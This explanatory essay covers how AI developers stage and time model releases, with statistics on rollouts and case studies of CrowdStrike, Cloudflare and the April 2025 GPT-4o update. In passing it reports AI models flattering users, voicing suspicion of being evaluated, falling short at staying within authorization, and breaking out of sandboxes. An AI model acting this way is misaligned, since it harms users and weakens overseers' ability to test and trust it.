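# How Often and in What Stages to Release New AI Capabilities into Products in Use

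## What is decided when a capability is released

Companies that build general-purpose AI models release new ones every few weeks or months, and most go into products that people already use, such as chat assistants, search engines, coding tools, and software that other firms have built on the same model. A release makes a model, or one of its functions, available to people outside the company that built it. For each release, the developer has to decide when it happens, who gets the model, which functions to make available, how much use to allow, and how people can return to the earlier version if the new one turns out badly. Developers often make these decisions weeks apart.

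Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon shows that who can use a capability, how much they can use it, and what it can do are separate decisions. Carbon is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models of its time. On 28 October 2026, Google opened it only to a select group of cybersecurity companies, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's new AI model*. On 10 November, it added paying developers, businesses, and subscribers to AI Ultra, a plan that starts at $100 a month in the United States, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026). Subscribers who picked Carbon inside Google Search had a daily limit on use. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a round-up drawn from the vendors' own pages, lists running code and operating a computer among the things Carbon could do, but not generating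 images or audio.

It was less clear whether users could return to the earlier model. Engineers call such a return a rollback, and it is possible only if the earlier version still runs. Diario TI's *Google presenta Gemini 4 Carbon y lo reserva primero a defensores* pointed out that Google did not say, when it announced Carbon, whether the model would replace its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, or run beside it. Argon stayed on Google's price list, so a developer unhappy with Carbon could send requests to Argon again. Users of the Gemini app had that option only until 18 November, when another new model, Gemini 4 Neon, replaced Argon there.

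Internal use is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, before or without release. Google's staff, for example, used Carbon before ordinary customers had it. Google reported that serious misalignment alerts (warnings that a model is acting against what its users intend) fell by almost 80 per cent for internal teams working with Carbon in live coding environments. Diario TI said that Google had published no method for its alignment figures and that no one independent had confirmed them.

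A staged release is one in which the developer adds users, functions or model versions in steps. Carbon's release was staged because Google added users this way. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised to roll the model out "gradually", but engineers use "gradual rollout" more narrowly, for raising the share of ordinary users who receive a change, say from 1 per cent to 10 and then to everyone. Google instead chose Carbon's first users by profession and the next ones by what they paid.

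A gate is a condition that a release must meet before its next stage begins, and it is hard to tell from outside whether Carbon had to meet one. Google DeepMind said that feedback from the first group would help it adjust the model's guardrails before it widened access, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model* (2026). The statement includes no result that would have stopped the second step. Argon had gone through the same two steps on 30 September and 13 October, and the interval was 13 days for both models. Two cases are few, but equal intervals look more like a waiting period than a test. OpenAI came closer to applying a gate with GPT-6.1 Astra. It held the model back in late September 2026 because the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New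 Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) recounts, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

### How updating a model differs from updating a program

An update to ordinary software changes some lines of code. It can break things elsewhere in the program, but an engineer can usually say what the change was for, write a test for it, and trace a fault to its cause. A new AI model has no comparable list of changes. Training sets all its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, together, and every answer the product gives, whether about tax law or a Python script, depends on the new parameters. A new model can therefore be better at coding but also have a different tone that nobody asked for. The developer also cannot write down the correct behaviour in advance, because users may type anything.

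Albergotti (2025), in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*, reported that developers find it hard to predict which capabilities a large training run will produce or which familiar traits it will alter, and that users attached to the old traits get annoyed. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, told him that the company tests heavily, but that "there's nothing that can replace hundreds of millions of users testing something". Kavukcuoglu was launching a product that day and had an interest in saying so, but he is right about sample size. A fault that turns up once in a million conversations will almost certainly stay hidden in a test of ten thousand. That doesn't mean hundreds of millions of users should all get a new capability at once.

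Testing before release also has a newer weakness. If a model acts differently when its output suggests that it has recognised a test, a good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave for customers. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026, voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company concedes this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

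Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general customers, and Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has verified. When Fable's filters block a risky cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. What a customer sees therefore depends on the model, the filters and the substitute, and the developer can change any of them. Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. That reduction may matter more than any gain in the model to a user whose legitimate work kept setting off the filters.

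An update to a model can also disrupt products that other companies have built on it through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Some changes cause an error. TecAdmin notes that Fable 5.2 returns one if a program tries to force it to use a particular tool, so the programmer learns of the problem on the first attempt. Other changes produce no error. According to the schedule that TecAdmin collected from Google's pages, requests for the old model Gemini 2.5 Pro go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December 2026. A company that hasn't changed its code will then have a different model in its product, and its customers may notice before it does. Larry Dignan, an analyst quoted by Diario TI, expects Google's faster pace to give dependent companies less time to evaluate new models and move to them.

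### Where the term "staged release" comes from

AI developers took the term from OpenAI's release of GPT-2, which was not a product update. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019, having trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, a rough measure of its size. OpenAI feared that people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam, so it published only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

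The phrase "staged release" first appeared in May, in an update to the same announcement. MIT Technology Review described it as a revision of the earlier stance, and reported that some researchers had considered the original decision a smart precaution while others had dismissed it as a publicity stunt. OpenAI's later documents present the nine months as a single process from the start, which makes the release seem more orderly than it was.

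| Month in 2019 | Size of the model published | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | A dataset of outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | A report on social impacts and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

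OpenAI defined staged release as "the gradual release of a family of models over time", and used the time between releases of GPT-2 for study. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), its staff monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns, and sorted possible abusers by skill, from curious amateurs through competent programmers to state-backed groups. Four outside institutions examined how readily people believe synthetic text, how extremists might exploit the model, what biases it had, and whether software could recognise its output. OpenAI also tracked who else could build such a model, and by August 2019 had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

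OpenAI reported its findings in November. In a Cornell University survey, people gave text from the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. The last increase was small, and OpenAI counted that in favour of publishing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on their own material) to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's output. But if it also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human writing, and one text in a hundred came from a machine, about five of every six flagged texts would be human work. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable system would need accuracy of 99.9 per cent or more.

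OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of misuse so far. Solaiman and colleagues had found people discussing misuse, most of them with little technical understanding, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. They attributed it to press coverage of the February announcement. This evidence is weaker than it may look because, as they acknowledge, monitoring public forums reveals little about states or capable criminals. Also, no one outside OpenAI and its partners could have misused the largest model while the company was still withholding it. Months without strong evidence of misuse of the smaller versions support releasing the largest one only if danger grows smoothly with size. The credibility scores suggest that it might, for one kind of danger.

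The findings probably did not decide the last step either. In August OpenAI said that partners' results or abuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan, but did not say how bad they would have to be. By November other organisations had released larger language models. OpenAI went ahead with the final stage anyway, saying it wanted to provide "a test case of a full staged release process". By then the delay offered very little protection, and its remaining value was as a demonstration for other developers.

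### How the meaning widened

OpenAI's May 2019 update named two mechanisms. Staged release meant publishing successively larger models to everyone, and "partnership-based sharing" meant giving selected researchers the larger versions early. Later writers used "staged release" for both. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that outside auditors examine models during a staged release, where the stages are groups of people rather than model sizes. It also proposes a neutral board to decide who receives early access, partly so that auditors need not fear losing it after unflattering findings.

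*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) uses an even broader definition, which covers any system released in stages "over a predetermined amount of time". One of its examples is Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. The company first let people use the model on its servers and planned to publish the weights, the model's learned parameters, later, but someone leaked them 12 days into the first stage. The stages were different forms of access to the same model. A predetermined period also differs from a gate, because it ends regardless of what the developer has learned.

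Most frontier models now stay on their developers' servers, and for these "staged release" has no exact meaning beyond starting with limited access and widening it later. The first stage may restrict who can use the model, as in the limited previews of 2026, leave out a function such as fine-tuning, or cap the volume of use. The purpose of staging has changed too. OpenAI could not recall GPT-2's weights once it had published them, so it first released smaller models to the whole public. The evidence from those early stages was therefore about different models from the one it was deciding whether to release. Google gave Carbon itself to a small group of security professionals with vetted accounts, so the evidence from its first stage came from people who do not behave like subscribers at large.

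Whether a staged release is worthwhile depends on how far a model goes beyond those already available and how good the developer's other precautions are. If the new model can do hardly any harm that earlier models could not, a narrow first stage would reveal few new dangers. That was a fair reason for scepticism about stages while advances in dangerous capability were small, but it is a weak one for cybersecurity in late 2026, when OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models at Critical, the highest level on its risk scale.

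### Timing and staging are separate choices

Cadence is how often releases happen and whether their timing is regular. Staging is how a release spreads from the first user to the last, whatever day it starts. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to be about going slowly, but a developer can choose each separately and combine them in four ways.

Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, is released to everyone at once on a regular schedule, with a new edition every April and October that anyone may download that day. Google's Chrome browser also follows a published calendar, but each new version goes to a small share of users before the rest. Gemini 3 followed no such calendar. Google launched it in its search engine, its app and its developer tools together on 18 November 2025. In the note that opens Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (2025), Pichai stressed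 that this was the first time a Gemini model had reached Search on day one. This launch was about as close to "all at once" as a frontier model comes, though a launch across all products can still leave out some countries or subscription levels. GPT-2 was released in steps, on no regular schedule.

Carbon belongs with GPT-2, although Pichai introduced it with a reminder that he had promised to release models "periodically". Google's releases don't appear to have followed a regular schedule. It announced Argon exactly four weeks before Carbon, but it released Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November, two days after Carbon's wider opening, and Neon six days after that.

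A developer can choose cadence and staging separately, but more frequent releases leave less time in each stage for faults to appear. Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app 36 days after Google had opened Argon to developers. A fault in Argon that took two months of ordinary use to appear would not have appeared in the app before the switch.

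## Rolling out to a growing share of users

A developer can estimate how long a stage must last for a fault to appear, at least in a gradual rollout, which is the form of staged release that software companies use most. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) gives two examples of such rollouts. Apple's App Store can release an app's update over seven days on a fixed schedule, and Google's Play store gives the developer more control over the pace.

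### The steps of a rollout

A company that wants to put a new model into a chat assistant with 10 million daily users first needs a feature switch, a server setting that determines which version each user gets. The old and new models run side by side, and the switch sends some users' requests to one and the rest to the other. The company can change each model's share of users without shipping new software, and can move everyone back the same way while the old model is still running. The switch should assign users rather than individual requests to a model, or the assistant's manner might change mid-conversation.

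The company has to decide who belongs to the canary group, the first people to get the new model. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for other companies' websites, releases new software first to its own employees, then to customers on free plans, and then to a growing percentage of all customers, according to its *Code Orange* (2025). Employees report faults quickly, but they use a product differently from customers. A random 1 per cent of customers is more representative, though these people have not volunteered to test anything.

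The company also needs a comparison group of people who still have the old model during the same hours. Without one, a rise in complaints on a Monday may only reflect the day of the week. In the usual method, as Li and colleagues describe it, the company picks users at random at each stage, so every step is also an A/B test (a randomised comparison of two versions). The comparison group has to come from the same population as the canary group, since employees differ from paying customers in too many ways. The comparison is most precise when half the users have each version, but the company can learn a lot about common faults from a small share. If 1 per cent of users normally meet an error each day, a rise to 1.1 per cent in a canary group of 100,000 would be clearly larger than chance variation.

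Next the company chooses what to measure. Error rates, response times and the number of abandoned conversations are easy to measure. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model flattered users, a fault that would not show up in an error count.

The team must also decide when to widen the rollout and when to stop it. At Cloudflare, every team that owns a piece of software must define the measures of success or failure, the rollout plan, and what to do if a step fails. The deployment system then follows the plan, monitors each step, and automatically restores the earlier version if one fails. Teams set different conditions, since some services need a longer wait before the change reaches more data centres, and others have such a low tolerance for errors that false alarms are likely. It helps to write these conditions down in advance, because a team that has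 worked on a release for months will be tempted to explain away a bad number.

### What a quiet first day proves

If no one comes to harm during the canary group's first day, the company can use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the rate of harm. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* trials succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run of successes this long would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

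(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

One per cent of 10 million users is 100,000 people. If none of them is harmed in a day, that puts the daily rate of harm below 3 in 100,000, or about 1 in 33,000. A fault that harms 1 user in 50,000 each day is within that bound, and it would hurt 200 people a day once everyone had the model.

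The company sees only the harm that people report. If users report one harm in ten, a day without reports sets a limit only on the rate of reported harm, and the true rate could be ten times that limit, about 1 in 3,300. To lower the limit on the true rate to 1 in 50,000, the company needs 1.5 million user-days (one person's use for one day) without a report. That takes 15 days at 1 per cent exposure and less than four hours at full exposure.

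Even the 15 days may be too few, because the rule requires independent trials. The same 100,000 people using a model for 15 days are not equivalent to 1.5 million different people. For example, if the fault appears only in a rare language that no one in the canary group writes in, extra days will not reveal it.

### What a small first group saves

Releasing a faulty model to fewer users harms fewer people each day, but it also produces fewer reports, so the company takes longer to discover the fault. The same example can show how these two effects balance. The product has 10 million daily users, a fault harms 1 in 50,000 of those exposed each day, users report one harm in ten, and the company takes three days after the first report to fix the fault.

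| | 1% exposure | Full exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the new model | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Harms per day | 2 | 200 |
| Expected harms up to the first report | 10 | 10 |
| Expected time to the first report | 5 days | 1.2 hours |
| Harms during the 3-day delay | 6 | 600 |
| Expected total | 16 | 610 |

The expected number of harms up to the first report is the same in both columns. Each harm has a one in ten chance of producing a report, however many other people have the model, so the first report takes ten harms on average. A small canary group spreads those ten harms over five days instead of about an hour. In this model, then, staging reduces only the harm that occurs between the first report and the fix, here by 594 people.

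The total can be put in a formula. If *r* is the share of harms that users report, *s* the share of users who have the new model, *H* the number of harms per day at full exposure, and *D* the delay in days, then:

expected harms = 1/*r* + *s* × *H* × *D*

The second term shrinks if the company exposes fewer people or reacts faster. At full exposure, if the company restores the old version within an hour of the first report, about 8 people would be harmed during the delay, which is close to the 6 at 1 per cent exposure and three days. Staging does not change the first term, but better reporting reduces it. A company that waits for five reports before it believes there is a fault should expect 50 harms by then in either column.

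The example overstates the benefit of staging because it assumes that the company stays at 1 per cent until the first report arrives. A real company doesn't know whether a fault exists, and it will widen the rollout after a period without reports. The chance of at least one report at 1 per cent exposure is 18 per cent in the first day and 75 per cent in the first week. A company that widens after a week without reports would therefore miss this fault one time in four, and then expose more users to it. Waiting 15 days, as the rule of three suggested, would raise the chance of catching it to 95 per cent. But a longer wait also keeps a good change from the people it would help, and Li and colleagues point out that this lost benefit adds up quickly for companies that release thousands of features a year.

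### Why repeated looks need a different test

For common events such as errors, the company can compare the two groups statistically. A standard test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when the new version is no different from the old. But this figure applies to a single look at the data, and people who run a rollout look every day or keep a dashboard open all the time. If they test each day's data separately for ten days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. If they instead test all the data collected so far each day, the tests share data and the chance is lower, at about 19 per cent, but still nearly four times what they meant to accept.

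Checking the results repeatedly can also let a bad version through. A team eager to expand the rollout may check every morning and go ahead the first time the numbers look fine. Over ten mornings, a faulty version has ten opportunities to look fine by chance instead of one.

Statisticians developed sequential tests for teams that check their results repeatedly. The simplest approach splits the acceptable chance of a false alarm among the checks. If the team plans ten checks and uses a threshold of 0.5 per cent for each, the chance of a false alarm across all ten is at most 5 per cent.

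A second kind of sequential test lets the team check the results after every session. Suppose the old model fails in 1 session in 1,000, and the team wants to know if the new model fails twice as often. The team keeps a running score that starts at 1. A failed session doubles the score, because a failure is twice as likely if the rate has doubled. A successful session multiplies the score by 0.998/0.999, which lowers it slightly. The team stops the rollout if the score reaches 20. If the new model is no worse than the old one, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team checks. If the failure rate has doubled, the score reaches 20 after roughly 8,000 sessions.

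A stricter threshold protects against false alarms, but it takes more evidence to cross, so a real fault continues for longer before the alarm. How strict the test should be depends on how much disruption a false alarm causes. If the system restores the old version automatically and the team can try again the next day, a false alarm is only a nuisance, and it may be sensible to accept quite a few of them.

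### Setting each step from a risk budget

These tests help a company decide whether to stop, but not whether the step after 1 per cent should be 2 per cent or 20. Li and colleagues found that companies' guidelines on step size were often ad hoc and qualitative, and proposed an algorithm that calculates each step. Before the rollout starts, the company sets a budget, which is the total loss it will accept during the rollout, and a tolerance, written δ, for the probability of exceeding that budget.

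They define the loss by comparing how users fare with the new version with how the same users would have fared with the old one. If *R* is the sum of these differences over everyone who has received the new version, a negative *R* means that the change has done damage. The budget *B* is also a negative number, and the requirement is that *R* stays above *B* with a probability of at least 1 − δ. No one can observe *R* directly, since a user with the new version has no old-version result to compare it with. The algorithm estimates *R* with the help of the comparison group. It works as follows:

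1. Divide the tolerance among the stages. With ten equal stages and a tolerance of 5 per cent, each stage may carry a risk of about 0.51 per cent.
2. After each stage, update the estimates of the average outcome under the old and the new version, along with the uncertainty in each.
3. Find the largest group for the next stage that keeps the probability of overspending within that stage's allowance. If outcomes follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, this comes down to solving a quadratic equation.
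4. Never give the new version to more than half the users, the point at which the comparison is most precise. If even a small group would be too risky, give it to no one.

A simplified calculation shows why the steps grow. Suppose 400 units of the budget remain, and the company estimates that each user with the new version costs it 0.5 units, with a standard error (the typical error of such an estimate) of 0.2. At a risk of 0.5 per cent, it has to plan for a loss of about 1.02 units per user, so the next group may have 394 people. If more data halve the standard error while the estimate stays at 0.5, the planning figure falls to about 0.76 and the group can grow to 528. The new version has not improved, but the company is more certain of how bad it is. (The full algorithm also allows for variation between individual users and for uncertainty about losses so far.)

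Li and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulated rollouts with ten stages of 500 users each. They tried a change that was better than the old version, one that was worse, and one that began worse but improved, as a feature might if engineers repaired it between stages. Larger budgets and tolerances generally led to faster rollouts. With a small budget and a low tolerance, the improving change sometimes never reached half the users. Holding back some of the budget or tolerance in the early stages sped up its rollout, because more was left once the change had become beneficial. They also tested the improving change with Thompson sampling, an established method that shifts users towards whichever version seems better. It began too aggressively or too cautiously depending on one setting, and did not stay within the budget.

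They then checked how often the rollout exceeded its budget, using 5,000 runs for each type of data and a tolerance of 5 per cent. It did so in about 1.2 per cent of runs, with similar figures for normally distributed outcomes, yes-or-no outcomes, and data with more extreme values. The control failed when the new version became steadily worse from stage to stage, because the algorithm sizes each step from the results of earlier ones. The algorithm would therefore have difficulty containing a fault that grows as people come to rely on a feature.

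The closest thing to a field test used data from a six-stage rollout at LinkedIn, where one of the paper's authors worked. For privacy reasons, the researchers had only group-level statistics, from which they simulated individual users. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their steps without an explicit budget, but the steps roughly matched those the algorithm would take with a budget of 1,500 units, much of it held back at first. This doesn't show that the algorithm succeeds in use, since nobody ran the rollout with it.

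The method also suits ordinary losses, such as slower answers or fewer completed tasks, better than rare and serious ones. If a fault harms 1 in 50,000 users a day, there is about a 1 per cent chance that it will harm anyone in a stage of 500 users on a given day, so the averages the algorithm relies on would hardly move.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

A company can release one kind of change in stages and send another to everyone at once. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. The *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating it. New versions of the sensor, the program that runs on each computer, went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to customers generally, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Data files that described suspicious behaviour went to all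 customers at once. CrowdStrike wanted these files to keep up with attackers, and it regarded them as configuration rather than code.

On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a sensor version from February, which defined 21 input fields for a new type of detection rule but supplied only 20 inputs. This did no damage at first because all the tests and earlier rules accepted any value in the 21st field. One of the two rules that CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st input beyond the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

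CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected Windows devices at 8.5 million. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed, so Microsoft published instructions for repairing them manually. The number of sensors online took until 29 July to return to about 99 per cent of its earlier level.

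A crash is hard to miss, so almost all of the damage happened before CrowdStrike reacted, which is when staging helps most. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one in a thousand of the affected computers and had reacted no faster, about 8,500 would have crashed.

CrowdStrike had trusted the file partly because it had already released four rules of the new type, one in March and three in April, without trouble. Four successes are weak evidence of safety. The approximation 3/*n* is too rough for so small a number, but the exact calculation behind it still allows a failure rate of up to 53 per cent. The four releases also did not test the fault, because none of them made the sensor read the 21st field. The staged rollout of the sensor itself had missed the mismatch for the same reason, as the fault stayed dormant at every stage.

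In August 2024, CrowdStrike reported that new rules would have to pass canary testing and then move through wider and wider rings of computers, with time to collect data in each. Customers gained more control over where and when they receive the rules. The company also added a check on the number of fields and another that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. Either check would have prevented this crash, while staging would only have reduced the number of computers affected. But staging also limits the damage from faults that no one has thought to check for.

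AI products also have fast-changing parts like these. A developer can rewrite the instructions a model receives in every conversation, or adjust the threshold at which a filter blocks a request, without changing the model. If someone is exploiting a gap in the filter, the developer has the same reason to hurry that CrowdStrike had. A policy that requires a staged rollout only for new models does not cover these changes.

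### Cloudflare, November 2025

The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 began with a permissions update that engineers were rolling out gradually across a cluster of database servers (Cloudflare, 2025). A query on that cluster produced a file for the machine-learning model that Cloudflare uses to tell automated traffic from human visitors. On the updated servers, the query returned duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 traits of web traffic, but the duplicates took it past 200, the most that the program reading it could handle. The program crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

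Cloudflare made the database change gradually, but the query ran every five minutes, and each new file went quickly to every machine in the network. The company had designed it that way so it could respond to new kinds of automated attack.

The gradual change even made the fault harder to diagnose. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated server, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside its network, went down by coincidence. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors on customers' traffic, but most services did not work normally again until 14:30, when engineers replaced the file with an earlier version.

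Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, Cloudflare made another instant configuration change, to protect customers from a vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. The change cut off 28 per cent of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare acknowledged that it had put software releases through gates but not configuration changes, and that near-instant deployment, though often useful, was "rarely necessary".

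Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (May 2026) reports that the repairs are complete. A new system, Snapstone, releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and can reverse them automatically. If the traffic-sorting program cannot read a new file, it keeps using the old one. Cloudflare expects that the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it, which is plausible but is the company's own assessment.

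The same account shows that gradual rollouts can be frequent. In one week, Cloudflare started more than 50 deployments of the system that runs customers' programs on its network, often before the previous one had finished. Free customers received each change first, so they carry most of the risk from new faults. Overlapping rollouts also make it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

The repair programme itself caused an outage before it was finished. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a new automated task for removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. Because of a bug, the task requested a list of all the blocks customers had brought to Cloudflare, instead of only those awaiting deletion, and began to delete them. It withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer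 found it and shut it down. The other customers were unaffected because the task worked through the list gradually. But it had no rule for stopping, and at the same pace it would have withdrawn the rest in about two and a half hours. Tuber and Trumic promised a circuit breaker that halts changes when they spread too fast or too broadly.

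## Harms that a gradual rollout does not show

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare could tell quickly that something had broken, because computers crashed and websites went down. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025, nothing crashed, and the numbers OpenAI was watching looked good. But the new version flattered people, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI had tried the update on a small share of users before releasing it to everyone, and the results had supported releasing it.

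### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two post-mortems, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The fuller one describes the last phase of training, in which a ChatGPT model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users tend to reward agreeable answers, so the thumbs data probably made the problem worse.

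OpenAI then tested the update in several ways. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions to test skills such as maths and coding as well as personality, generally looked good. Safety evaluations, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidance for its models already discouraged it. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test that tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users who had the new version seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that these users were also more likely to come back daily.

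OpenAI also had experts talk to the model. OpenAI says that some of them felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's staff had found the fault before release, and the failure was in the decision to release the model anyway.

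OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers. That mistake is easier to see afterwards. A feeling that a model is slightly off gives a manager little to act on, and a company that stopped every release on such a feeling might release very little. A test for sycophancy could have shown whether the suspicion was right.

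The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday 25 April. Users complained right away, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives in every conversation. The rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours.

OpenAI returned users to a version from late March that was itself too sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. It did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. If the comparison group in the A/B test had the March version, as seems likely, the test could only have shown how much worse the new version was than one that was already too sycophantic.

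OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes add an "alpha" phase for volunteers. Announcements should help, because people who know about an update can connect it with a change in how the model behaves. The alpha phase may help less with the most serious harms, because people who volunteer to test software are unlikely to resemble those most at risk.

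### A measure that rewards the fault

OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the update and to judge it. If training teaches a model to win approval, the model will score well on a test that counts approval, whether or not its answers are good. A larger or longer A/B test would have measured approval more precisely and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

It would help to use a measure that doesn't depend on whether the user is pleased. For example, a tester could describe each of several quarrels twice, once from each side, and count how often the model tells both people they are right. The company could also score a random sample of the canary group's conversations for flattery.

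In its first post-mortem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than a click after a single answer, but it may not be enough. Someone who returns every day may find the product useful or may be growing dependent on it, and a count of returning users cannot distinguish the two. The pressure to raise that count has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

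A better measure can also lose its value once a developer trains on it. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. This is a sensible way to reduce flattery, but a model trained this way may learn to avoid only the kinds that the scoring system detects. A test with a separate scoring system would be stronger evidence that flattery has decreased.

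### Harm that builds up over weeks

A chatbot that calls a strange idea brilliant may do little damage on the first day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe users who felt the effects of such conversations for weeks or months. They also describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have been a result of their troubles rather than the cause, but either way, a two-day rollout could not have shown a pattern like this.

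Here a longer stage helps, as long as the same people keep the new version throughout and a comparison group keeps the old one. Adding more people for the same few days does not, because none of them will have used the model for long. The company also has to measure something that changes slowly, such as hours of use or how often people see their friends. (Drug companies have a similar problem with side effects that appear only after a medicine is on sale.)

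When updates are frequent, a long stage fills much of the time between them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or about one every ten weeks, so a six-week stage would have taken up more than half of each interval.

Simulation is quicker. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported new tests that simulate extended conversations. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built DelusionEval, which gives a model the earlier part of a real conversation from an episode of psychological harm and examines how it responds. Tests like these can show whether a model behaves worse late in a long conversation, but not how a month of such conversations affects a person.

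### Harm to people other than the user

If a man asks ChatGPT whether to cut off contact with his sister and gives its warm, one-sided answer a thumbs up, his sister has no way to rate that answer. The harm can also be far worse. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that linked extended ChatGPT conversations to a murder-suicide and a mass shooting, among other cases. The link does not establish that the chatbot caused either.

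More user feedback would not reveal this kind of harm, because users who are happy with bad advice don't complain about it. A longer stage would not help much either if the company still hears only from users. An A/B test would also help little, because the sister may be in either group or may not use ChatGPT at all.

Reports from relatives, doctors, teachers and the police would help to detect faulty updates. These people need a way to tell the company what happened, and the company needs a record of which version each account had on each day. OpenAI sends parents safety alerts about their children, and in February 2026 it was planning to let adults name a trusted contact who would receive similar warnings. These features would help with detection only if the people who receive the warnings can also report back to the company.

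### Rare and severe harm

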